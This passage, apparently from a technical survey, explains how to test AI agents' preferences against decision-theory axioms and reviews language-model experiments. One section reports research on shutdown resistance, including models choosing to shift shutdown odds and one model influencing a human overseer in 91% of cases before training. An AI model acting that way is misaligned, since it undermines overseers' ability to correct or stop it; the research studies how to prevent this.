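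Some arguments about AI agents use acyclicity, a condition weaker than transitivity that forbids only cycles of strict preferences. An agent with A⁺ ≻ A, A ~ B and B ~ A⁺ satisfies acyclicity but violates transitivity. This pattern matters for testing completeness.

### The sweetening test

Suppose an AI agent is choosing between two draft reports. Draft A is more thorough, and draft B will be ready sooner. The agent prefers A⁺, which is draft A with one typo corrected, to A. If the agent has no strict preference between A and B or between A⁺ and B, its preferences are insensitive to this sweetening.

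This agent's preferences can't be both complete and transitive. If they were complete, the agent would be indifferent wherever it has no strict preference, so A ~ B and B ~ A⁺. Then A ≽ B ≽ A⁺, so transitivity would give A ≽ A⁺, which contradicts A⁺ ≻ A.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must have a preferential gap between A and B and another between A⁺ and B. Indifference between A and B would make A⁺ strictly better than B, and indifference between A⁺ and B would make B strictly better than A, but the agent has neither preference. A large enough improvement to A may still produce a preference. For example, the agent might well prefer draft A if it could have it ready as soon as draft B.

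One could instead keep completeness and give up transitivity. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five, but is indifferent between any two cups whose sugar content differs by a hundredth of a lump. A long enough series of such cups leads from one lump to five. This person can compare any two cups, but his indifference isn't transitive. Similarly, an agent might notice the typo when comparing A⁺ directly with A, but weigh thoroughness against speed too coarsely for the typo to matter. The sweetening test cannot distinguish this agent from one with a preferential gap, but it does show that no single utility function represents the agent's preferences over these options.

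### Observing that a preference is absent

Before applying the sweetening test, a tester has to establish that the agent has no strict preference between A and B. There are several ways to do this, and each relies on auxiliary assumptions.

An experimenter can let the agent defer its choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) uses a model in which people choose when some option is best and defer when they can't compare the options. This model explained behaviour better than ordinary rational choice did for most of the subjects whose departures from standard rationality lay in their deferrals. But people also defer because no option is good enough, or because they expect to learn more later. A language model may decline to choose because its developers trained it to avoid expressing opinions. Charging a small price for deferral helps to rule out indifference, since an indifferent agent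 has no reason to pay when it can pick at random.

Another method is to give the agent a default and see whether it switches. Suppose it keeps A when offered B⁺, and keeps B when offered A⁺. An agent indifferent between A and B would switch in both cases to get the bonus. The test assumes that the bonus outweighs any drawback of switching and that owning something doesn't make it more attractive. It also treats "A, having started with A" and "A, having started with B" as the same outcome.

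The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences can rationally make intransitive choices. The agent with the draft reports might choose B over A⁺ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday. Anyone who reads each choice as a preference will see the cycle A ≽ B ≽ A⁺ ≻ A, although the agent never chose an option when a strictly better one was available. (Whether someone could exploit such an agent is a question for the section on money pumps.)

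Small payments can turn forced choices into a test of completeness if we assume transitivity. Let A⁺ and B⁺ be A and B with a small payment added, and suppose the agent picks B over A⁺ and A over B⁺. If A were at least as good as B, A⁺ would be strictly better than B, but the agent picked B. The same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that B is not at least as good as A. So neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, which violates completeness. The argument also assumes that the agent values the payment, never picks a strictly worse option by mistake and keeps the same preferences between the two questions.

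One can also repeat a question and take varying answers as a sign that there is no strict preference. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) sets out criteria that random choices must meet if they come from indifference or indecision. But varying answers can also come from mistakes, changing tastes or a liking for variety. In a language model, they may come from the sampling settings, which control how random each answer is. In models of noisy utility, discussed in a later section, a 60–40 split would count as a slight preference.

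Eliaz and Ok use choices from larger menus. Suppose we know every option the agent would be willing to pick from each menu. From A and B it would pick either, from A and A⁺ only A⁺, and from A⁺ and B either. A and B are then not equally good to the agent, because equally good options would be interchangeable in any menu, and it would pick B but not A when A⁺ is available. Offered all three, it would pick A⁺ or B, but not A. This violates the standard Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which requires that if the agent would pick either A or B from one menu, then from any other menu containing both it would be willing to pick either one or neither. So Eliaz and Ok use a weaker axiom that allows this pattern.

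Eliaz and Ok's method requires the tester to know every option the agent finds acceptable, but a single choice shows only one. Experimenters can repeat the question or let subjects select several options, but *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) still calls separating strict preference, indifference and indecision a challenging task. The method also needs a third option that compares differently with A and with B. Eliaz and Ok impose a regularity condition to ensure, roughly, that such an option exists whenever the agent can't compare A and B. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this condition places no further restriction on the choices themselves. If no third option separates A from B, choices from menus can't show whether the agent is indifferent between them or can't compare them.

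### Expected utility without completeness

Part of expected-utility theory still holds without completeness. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that when preferences satisfy the other axioms but may have gaps, under suitable conditions there is a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any lottery the agent strictly prefers over another. A higher expected utility does not always imply a strict preference, because the function also ranks pairs that the agent cannot compare.

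Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to represent the gaps too. They used a set U of utility functions instead of a single one, with

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The agent strictly prefers lottery L to another lottery if every function in U ranks L at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If two functions in U rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the agent has a gap between those lotteries. A set U that represents the agent's preferences in this way exists if those preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a strong form of continuity, and if every lottery is at least as good as itself.

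For the draft reports, let u₁ put more weight on thoroughness and u₂ more weight on speed. C is a third draft that is mediocre in both respects.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 |
| A⁺ | 7 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Both functions rank A⁺ above A, but they disagree about how A and A⁺ each compare with B, so the agent is insensitive to the sweetening. The sum u₁ + u₂, a utility function of Aumann's kind, gives A⁺ a value of 10 and B a value of 8, although the agent has no preference between them.

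The theory still rules out some behaviour. The agent can't strictly prefer A to A⁺, and its strict preferences can't form a cycle. It has gaps between A and C and between B and C, but it must prefer a coin flip between A and B to C, because the coin flip has an expected utility of 4 on both functions. Reliably choosing C instead would refute this pair of utility functions. How much the theory rules out depends on the size of U. If U contains every possible utility function, the agent can't compare any two different lotteries, so every record of forced choices is again consistent with the theory.

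One might object to the preference for the coin flip because the agent prefers neither of its possible results to C. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has proposed a principle that rules out such preferences. This principle, Negative Dominance, says that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman showed that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. Anyone who wants to test an agent with incomplete preferences therefore has to decide whether to expect it to satisfy Negative Dominance or independence.

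The discussion so far assumes lotteries with known probabilities. If the agent has to estimate the probabilities, a gap in its preferences may come from uncertain beliefs instead of conflicting tastes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) formalizes this distinction.

### Training AI agents to have incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a safety feature. An AI agent that prefers to keep running might resist being shut down, and one that prefers to stop might misbehave to get shut down. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have one of these incentives, but the theorems assume complete preferences. Exact indifference between early and late shutdown would be fragile, because any small improvement to either option would create a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference between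 the two after such an improvement.

Thornley's condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete run of the agent up to its shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds 4 more steps and brings a more valuable coin within reach.

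The agent plays the same grid many times in a row and can't remember its earlier runs. The reward for a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent chose the long run in each of its first four attempts. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. The reward favours the neglected length, but an agent without memory can't tell which length that is. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

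Thornley and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for a 50–50 split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that had to cope with unfamiliar grids, trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. New results from the project appeared under the same title in June 2026, for two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models answered questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo, where they could keep the default shutdown time or request a longer run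 that allowed a better score. The table compares each trained system with a similar one trained on ordinary rewards or, for the two larger models, with the same model before this training.

| System | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: trained | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural network, PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
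| Neural network, A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The scores for the neural networks come from 200 test grids based on designs not used in training. On 1,000 test questions, the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. These totals alone don't show that the model chose randomly, since it could answer each question predictably and still split its answers across questions. The neutrality score is better evidence because it averages scores for individual questions.

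### From random choice to shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses randomly between lengths of time before shutdown usually won't choose randomly between allowing and resisting shutdown. They say that real decisions usually involve lotteries over these lengths, that resisting shutdown usually takes resources, and that a competent agent without a preference between two outcomes won't spend resources to make one of them more likely. They call their full argument somewhat speculative.

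The June 2026 experiments tested this prediction. In one question, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, which would give the speech a score of 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, which would give it a score of 9. The model can act to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the effort lowers both scores by one point. Acting raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late. Over 500 such questions, Qwen's average probability of acting fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which acting was the more likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

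More random answers would have moved these averages towards 0.5, so randomness alone can't explain the change. It could explain an earlier result from Cullen and colleagues, where training reduced the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. The control questions favour the predicted explanation for Qwen, which tended to act when acting improved the score at both shutdown times and was close to 50–50 when acting carried no penalty. Llama still tended not to act in either case, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. The questions only describe a shutdown, and a model may behave differently when it can affect a real one.

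### Indifference or a gap?

Random choice between trajectories of different lengths could also express indifference, in which case the agent's preferences might be complete. Thornley and colleagues respond with a version of the sweetening test. A POST agent has no preference between a short trajectory s and either of two long trajectories, l₁ and l₂, but it prefers l₂ to l₁. If indifference is transitive, at least one of the two missing preferences must be a preferential gap rather than indifference.

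This shows that, given transitivity, POST requires incomplete preferences, but not that the agents on the grids had them. Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid, so the comparisons that make up the pattern came from different agents. The language models are better evidence. Cullen and colleagues offered a single fine-tuned model long options worth between 1 and 25 coins more than the short ones, and its average neutrality was still 0.97. After pressing the button, it never took the less valuable coin. If the model treats coins the same way across questions, its choices are insensitive to sweetening. A more direct test would pair the same short option with two different long options, then ask the same model to choose between the two long ones.

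Even a clear result would depend on how the tester defines an outcome. The trained agents lack a preference between single runs of different lengths, but this counts as incompleteness only if the tester treats each run as a separate choice. If the outcome is the whole series of runs, ordinary expected-reward maximisation explains the same behaviour, since Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises expected reward over the series is maximally neutral.

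Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less effective. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 10, an agent that chooses each half the time collects 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 10. Both get a usefulness score of 1, because the score compares each agent only with others that chose the same length. Thorstad notes that the loss grows without limit as the long run gets more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and plan to test neutral agents for that too.

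Neutral agents may also violate independence. Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality+ from POST and some further conditions. Under this rule, the agent adds up a lottery's expected utility given each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Let L be an even chance of a short run worth 10 and a long run worth 0, and M an even chance of a short run worth 0 and a long run worth 9. The totals are 10 and 9, so the agent chooses L. Mixing each lottery half and half with a certain short run worth 0 reverses the choice. In the mixture with L, a short run is worth 10 only a third of the time, so the total falls to about 3.3. The total for the mixture with M is still 9, so the agent chooses that mixture, although independence requires it to choose the mixture with L.

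## Independence

If an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, we can give every lottery a number so that better lotteries get higher numbers. These numbers could depend on the probabilities in almost any way. Independence requires them to be probability-weighted averages of the utilities of the outcomes. So when the probabilities are known, nearly everything expected-utility theory predicts beyond the absence of preference cycles comes from independence. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly distinguishes a function that only ranks sure options from the function inside the expectation, which comes from preferences over lotteries.

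### Straight, parallel indifference lines

Take three outcomes with utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃, and write a lottery as (p₁, p₂, p₃). The probabilities add up to 1, so two of them are enough to locate the lottery on a diagram. Put p₁, the chance of the worst outcome, on the horizontal axis and p₃, the chance of the best, on the vertical axis. The possible lotteries then fill a triangle, with the middle outcome for certain at the origin. An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. The expected utility of a lottery is

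u₂ − p₁(u₂ − u₁) + p₃(u₃ − u₂),

so every indifference line is straight and has the same slope, s = (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂). In the parcel example from the first section, the utilities were 0, 0.8 and 1, which gives s = 0.8/0.2 = 4. Starting from a parcel that arrives tomorrow, the agent accepts one more percentage point of never getting it in exchange for four more points of getting it today.

The same shape follows directly from the axiom. Suppose L ~ M. If we mix both with M, independence implies that every mixture of L and M is as good as M, so the line between them is an indifference line. If we mix both with another lottery N, the two new lotteries are also equally good, and the segment between them is a shorter, parallel copy of the first. N can be anywhere in the triangle, so the indifference lines are parallel everywhere.

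### An exact test for a finite record

From here on, pᵢ and qᵢ each stand for a whole lottery. Suppose an agent has strictly preferred pᵢ to qᵢ for each i from 1 to n. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ be the list of differences in each outcome's probability. A utility function u fits this record of preferences if dᵢ · u > 0 for every i, where dᵢ · u is the sum of each difference times the utility of its outcome.

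Such a function exists if and only if there are no weights λ₁, …, λₙ, all non-negative and not all zero, for which

λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₙdₙ = 0.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a test of this kind in 1975. It applies a theorem of the alternative, which states that exactly one of two systems of linear conditions has a solution.

If u fits, every dᵢ · u is positive, so their weighted sum is positive too and the differences can't cancel. Conversely, if no weighted average of the dᵢ is zero, the weighted average closest to zero can serve as u. If its product with some dᵢ were not positive, moving a little towards that dᵢ would give a weighted average even closer to zero.

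When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the differences cancel if and only if the mixture of the chosen lotteries is the same lottery as the corresponding mixture of the rejected ones. By independence and transitivity, the agent would then have to prefer a lottery to itself, as with the three coin-flip choices in the first section. This argument doesn't use completeness, so preferential gaps elsewhere can't explain a failure of the condition. It does require the recorded preferences to be strict, which a single forced choice does not establish.

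A preference cycle is one case in which the weighted differences between preferred and rejected lotteries cancel. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, then (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0, with equal weights. A direct violation of the independence axiom is another case. If an agent prefers L to M but prefers αM + (1−α)N to αL + (1−α)N, the differences are L − M and α(M − L), which cancel with weights α and 1. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that, for a consumer's purchases, the absence of cycles is the only consequence of maximising an increasing utility function. Expected utility, by contrast, can fail on a record that contains no cycle.

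A computer can run the test by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the utilities and a margin t:

maximise t, subject to dᵢ · u ≥ t for every i, with every utility between 0 and 1.

Equal utilities always give t = 0. If the maximum is above zero, the solver has found a utility function that fits. If it is zero, no function fits, and the solution of the dual problem (a companion problem that most solvers handle at the same time) gives the weights λ, which identify a set of conflicting choices. Weak preferences are written as dᵢ · u ≥ 0, without the margin. When they are included, the differences refute the theory only if a strict preference gets some of the weight. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses linear programming to find which rankings of a finite set of lotteries are compatible with expected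 utility.

### The Allais and common-ratio problems

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. It consists of two choices between lotteries over $0, $1 million and $5 million. Many people choose as follows:

| | $0 | $1m | $5m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice: chosen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First choice: rejected | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Difference | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
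| Second choice: chosen | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second choice: rejected | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Difference | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.10 |

The two differences add to zero, so no utility function fits both choices. An even mixture of the chosen lotteries and an even mixture of the rejected ones are both (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). In the triangle, the segment joining the two options has a slope of 10 in both problems, but the first choice requires indifference lines steeper than that and the second requires flatter ones.

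The second problem is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million in both options is replaced with an 89% chance of nothing. Economists therefore call the pattern a common-consequence effect. In the related common-ratio effect, the winning probabilities in both options shrink by the same factor. *Projective Expected Utility* (La Mura, 2008) gives a version in which most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Subtracting the rejected option's probabilities of $0, $3,000 and $4,000 from the preferred option's gives (−0.20, 1, −0.80) for the first choice and (0.05, −0.25, 0.20) for the second. The first difference plus four times the second is zero.

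Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, use a scheme that generates both kinds of problem from two prizes, H > M > 0, and two probabilities, p and r:

- A is M for certain.
- B is H with probability p.
- B′ is H with probability pr and M with probability 1 − r.
- C is M with probability r.
- D is H with probability pr.

Any remaining probability goes to a payoff of $0. Choosing A over B but D over C is the common-ratio effect, and choosing A over B′ but D over C is the common-consequence effect. Setting p = 10/11 and r = 0.11 gives Allais's numbers. A tester can vary the four numbers to create as many new problems as needed.

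### What a violation refutes

Independence is the obvious candidate, but the calculation also relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption from the first section that it makes no difference whether chance operates in one stage or two. Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the prize is either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and it has to choose between those prizes beforehand. The overall probabilities are the same as in the second common-ratio choice, 25% for $3,000 and 20% for $4,000. An agent might still choose $3,000 here and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the one-stage version. Those two choices refute reduction, but the agent could still obey independence between stages. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a two-stage version in the 1970s, most people chose the prize that was certain in the second stage.

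The fault may instead lie in how we describe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million could be worse than ordinary bad luck. If we count it as a fourth outcome, the utility differences in Allais's problem no longer cancel, so expected utility can fit both common choices. For example, suppose the utilities are 0 for ordinary $0, −20 for $0 after refusing the million, 90 for $1 million and 100 for $5 million. The certain million then has a higher expected utility than the gamble (90 to 89.9), and in the second problem the 10% chance of $5 million has a higher expected utility than the 11% chance of $1 million (10 to 9.9). *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) generalizes this idea by including in each outcome what the agent would have received from the other option.

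As with Maurice's holidays, a defender of independence who can redescribe outcomes without limit can reconcile it with any choices. But the regret explanation also predicts that an agent with these utilities would rather be given the gamble outright than be offered the million and refuse it. If a tester finds no sign of that preference, the explanation looks weak.

Whether choices violate expected utility can depend on whether outcomes are defined as total wealth or as changes in wealth. Kahneman and Tversky gave people $1,000 and offered them a choice between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. They also gave people $2,000 and made them choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most chose the certain gain in the first case and the gamble in the second. If the outcomes are final amounts, the two problems are identical and the answers contradict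 each other. If the outcomes are gains and losses, the problems differ and the answers need not contradict each other. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) treats this pair as a clear violation of expected utility, which assumes that the outcomes are final amounts.

La Mura argues that the outcomes that matter to a decision-maker rarely match the experimenter's and are not directly measurable. His model replaces the list of utilities with a symmetric matrix, so three outcomes require six free numbers instead of three. The model accommodates Allais's choices, but only by ruling out less behaviour than expected utility does.

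Random mistakes are another possible explanation. In the common-ratio problem, the utility difference between C and D is only r times the difference between A and B, so an agent that makes more mistakes when options are close in utility will err more often on the second pair. Suppose an expected-utility agent picks A over B 80% of the time. With r = 0.25 and a standard (logistic) model of noise, it picks C over D only 59% of the time. It then shows the common-ratio effect in 33% of trials and the opposite pattern in 12%, although its preferences satisfy independence. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) concludes that the usual paired-choice test is biased against expected utility for this reason. This conclusion also bears on the human evidence, including a 2023 count, cited in the same paper, in which 78% of 143 studies found results consistent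 with the common-ratio effect.

A tester could require a majority reversal, with A chosen over B and D chosen over C more than half the time each, because noise of this kind can't produce one. Or the tester could use common-consequence pairs, in which A and B′ differ in expected utility by exactly as much as C and D, so noise produces both reversals equally often. A third option is to ask the agent to price each lottery, but prices may not reveal the same preferences as choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a 25,920-call experiment in which four recent language models tended to choose one gamble and then set a higher price on the other.

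The linear-programming test also doesn't measure how serious a violation is, since t is zero for every record that fails. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) therefore measures how far the data are from expected utility. It also describes an earlier index, by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, that counts how many alternatives must be swapped with the chosen ones to make the choices fit a given preference ranking. Some violations are small by such standards. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) considers an agent whose common-ratio choices follow a leading rival to expected utility, and finds that changing the mixing probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile those four lotteries with an approximate form of independence.

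### Rank-dependent utility and betweenness

Several theories accept Allais's choices as genuine preferences. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory (1979) replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p). If w(0.1) = 0.2, a lottery with ten prizes between $90 and $99, each with probability 0.1, has a total weight of 2, so the theory ranks it above a certain $100 even though every prize is smaller. As *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) explains, the later cumulative version avoids this by applying the weighting function to cumulative probabilities.

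Rank-dependent utility uses the same idea. For three outcomes, and with p₁, p₂ and p₃ again standing for probabilities, the value of a lottery is

u₁ + w(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + w(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

Rank-dependent utility multiplies each step up in utility by a weight w(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. Now let w(p) = p² and let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. In Allais's first problem, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent takes the certain million. In the second, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million. These are the choices Allais described. In general, rank-dependent utility can produce both choices when the step from a 99% to a 100% chance adds more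 weight than the step from 10% to 11%.

Betweenness theories replace independence with a weaker condition. If L ≻ M, every mixture of the two must be worse than L and better than M. Indifference lines are then straight but need not be parallel. One such theory, weighted utility, gives some outcomes more weight in the average. Suppose the three utilities are 0, 1 and 1.3, and $0 has five times the weight of the other outcomes. The certain million is worth 1 and the gamble (0.89 + 0.13)/(0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.98. In the second problem, the chosen lottery is worth about 0.028 and the rejected one about 0.024, so this agent also makes both of Allais's choices.

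A tester can separate the two theories by asking about mixtures. The rank-dependent agent above values $1 million for certain at 1 and a 70% chance of $5 million at 0.98, but it values an even mixture of them at 0.85² + 0.35² = 0.845. It would therefore choose either one over the mixture, which violates betweenness. This also violates expected utility. If L and M are the two options and X = ½L + ½M is their mixture, then (L − X) + (M − X) = 0, so L and M cannot both have a higher expected utility than X.

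| Strict preferences observed | Expected utility | Betweenness | Rank-dependent utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allais's two choices | ruled out | allowed | allowed |
| L and M both preferred to their mixture | ruled out | ruled out | allowed |
| A lottery with a worse chance of reaching every level | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The last row assumes that more money is better. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021) note that theories developed in response to Allais generally relax independence but keep a consistent ranking and the rule that more is better. Evidence against either of those would therefore count against the rivals as well. (Whether someone could exploit an agent that violates independence is a question for the section on money pumps.)

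### Results on language models

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, on Allais's problem. The model violated independence, but in the opposite direction from most people. This counts against expected utility just as much as the usual human answer does, because both differences change sign and still cancel. It also counts against the idea that the model simply copied that answer.

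Puutio and Do ran four kinds of test on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT-Mini, collecting 1,600 completions in total. On Allais-type lotteries, the models violated independence 36% of the time on average, which Puutio and Do describe as strikingly human-like. This rate is hard to interpret without a model of noise. If each violation is an inconsistent pair of answers, a model answering at random would violate independence half the time, and an expected-utility agent that gave the wrong answer to one question in five would violate it 32% of the time.

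The models could also have memorised the problems. Puutio and Do adapted theirs from classic experiments, and Bini and colleagues used published psychology questions. Textbooks print such questions with the majority answer and an explanation of why it is inconsistent. A model trained on them might repeat the majority answer or give the consistent one, and neither would tell us much about how it chooses between unfamiliar lotteries. Bini and colleagues found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six, and the older Claude 2 to one of six. They suggest that training on human feedback is partly responsible, but better recall of famous experiments might produce the same trend.

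In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 against 3,500 for certain, in versions with gains and with losses. They changed the numbers to make memorisation less likely and asked each question ten times. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. For the conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5, and the order of the options strongly affected their choices.

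An agent that always maximises expected payoff satisfies independence, with money as its utility. But the three pairs could not have revealed a violation. No prize other than zero appears in more than one pair, so the differences between the options in each pair can never cancel across pairs. If a model gives the same answer each time it sees a pair with stated probabilities, some utility function fits its answers, whatever they are. The study is good evidence about these models' attitudes to risk in the gambles it used, but only indirect evidence about independence.

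*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google, across the whole triangle of three-outcome gambles and compared them with the predictions of expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. Neither theory captured the general shape of the preferences. A model that violates independence therefore may not fit any of the theories designed for people.

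Models are not especially good at predicting people's violations either. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5 predict the lottery choices of 267 people. It predicted 74% correctly when given 13 earlier choices by the same person and 71% when given instructions the person had written. People who more often showed Allais-type patterns were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models answered questions on behalf of particular individuals. On the Allais problem, the correlation between the models' answers and the individuals' own was 0.02 to 0.08.

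A stronger test of independence would use many new pairs of lotteries over the same few prizes, with random numbers and a changed story to make the model less likely to recognise a famous paradox. The tester would ask each question in both orders, treat only stable answers as strict preferences, and run the linear program on all those preferences together. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes an independence test in a battery covering all four axioms. The section on tests of the axioms describes that battery.

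## Continuity

Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. If an agent prefers L to M and M to N, then N can't be so bad that the agent chooses M over every gamble between L and N, however small the chance of N. Nor can L be so good that the agent chooses every such gamble over M, however small the chance of L. Unlike independence, continuity excludes no finite record of choices on its own. Adding it to the other three axioms also excludes no finite record that those three allow.

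### Why no finite record refutes it

Suppose L is $100, M is $0 and N is a forbidden event, such as an AI agent deleting its user's backups. Continuity requires only that the agent accept some nonzero chance of the event in return for $100. As the first section explained, no number of refusals can refute this kind of claim, because there are always smaller chances left to try.

An agent that really does violate continuity can't be caught by combining its refusals with its other choices. One such agent prefers whichever lottery has the lower chance of the forbidden event, and compares expected money only when the chances are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls the corresponding axiom Safety First: any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. For this agent, αL + (1−α)N is worse than M at every α below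 1, so continuity fails.

Take an ordinary expected-utility agent that values m dollars at m and the forbidden event at −K. If the event brings no money, a lottery's expected utility is its expected payout in dollars minus K times the chance of the event. Suppose payouts range from $0 to $100, and the chances of the event in any two tested lotteries are either equal or differ by at least 0.001.

- If the chances are equal, the penalties cancel and expected money decides, as it does for the lexicographic agent.
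- If they differ, choosing the safer lottery reduces the expected penalty by at least 0.001K and costs at most 100 in expected money. With K above 100,000, the reduction is worth more than 100, so the ordinary agent also chooses the safer lottery.

Any penalty K above 100,000 therefore reproduces every choice. For example, if K is 150,000, a lottery with a 1% chance of the event and $100 otherwise has an expected utility of 99 − 1,500 = −1,401, while one with a 0.9% chance and nothing otherwise has −1,350, so both agents choose the second lottery. The same argument works for any finite set of lotteries, because their chances of the event have a smallest nonzero difference δ, and any K above 100/δ is large enough. Emelichev and Kravtsov (1995), in *Lexicographic optima in the multicriteria discrete optimization problem*, proved more generally that on a finite set of options, a weighted sum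 of the criteria can produce any lexicographic optimum.

A tester can still refute any particular penalty. With K at 150,000, the ordinary agent would accept a one-in-a-million chance of the event for anything much above 15 cents. If the real agent refuses $100 at those odds, K must be roughly 100 million or more. Further refusals can raise this lower bound, but they can't show that the penalty is infinite. The lexicographic rule is easy to refute, because an agent that knowingly accepts a higher chance of the event in return for money doesn't follow it.

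The result extends to every agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. As the section on independence showed, if no utility function fits a finite record of strict preferences, that record already conflicts with independence and transitivity. So an ordinary utility function fits any such record that the three axioms allow, and adding continuity rules out no further records.

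All of this assumes that each choice is between finitely many options. Suppose a tester offers a gamble between $100 and the event, and lets the agent choose any probability of the event above zero, but the agent prefers to take nothing. That one refusal rejects infinitely many gambles. If the agent also prefers $100 to taking nothing, and taking nothing to the event, the refusal contradicts continuity. But nobody can make this offer in practice, because the tester would have to produce arbitrarily small probabilities, and an agent can name only finitely many numbers in an answer of limited length.

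### What continuity adds to the theorem

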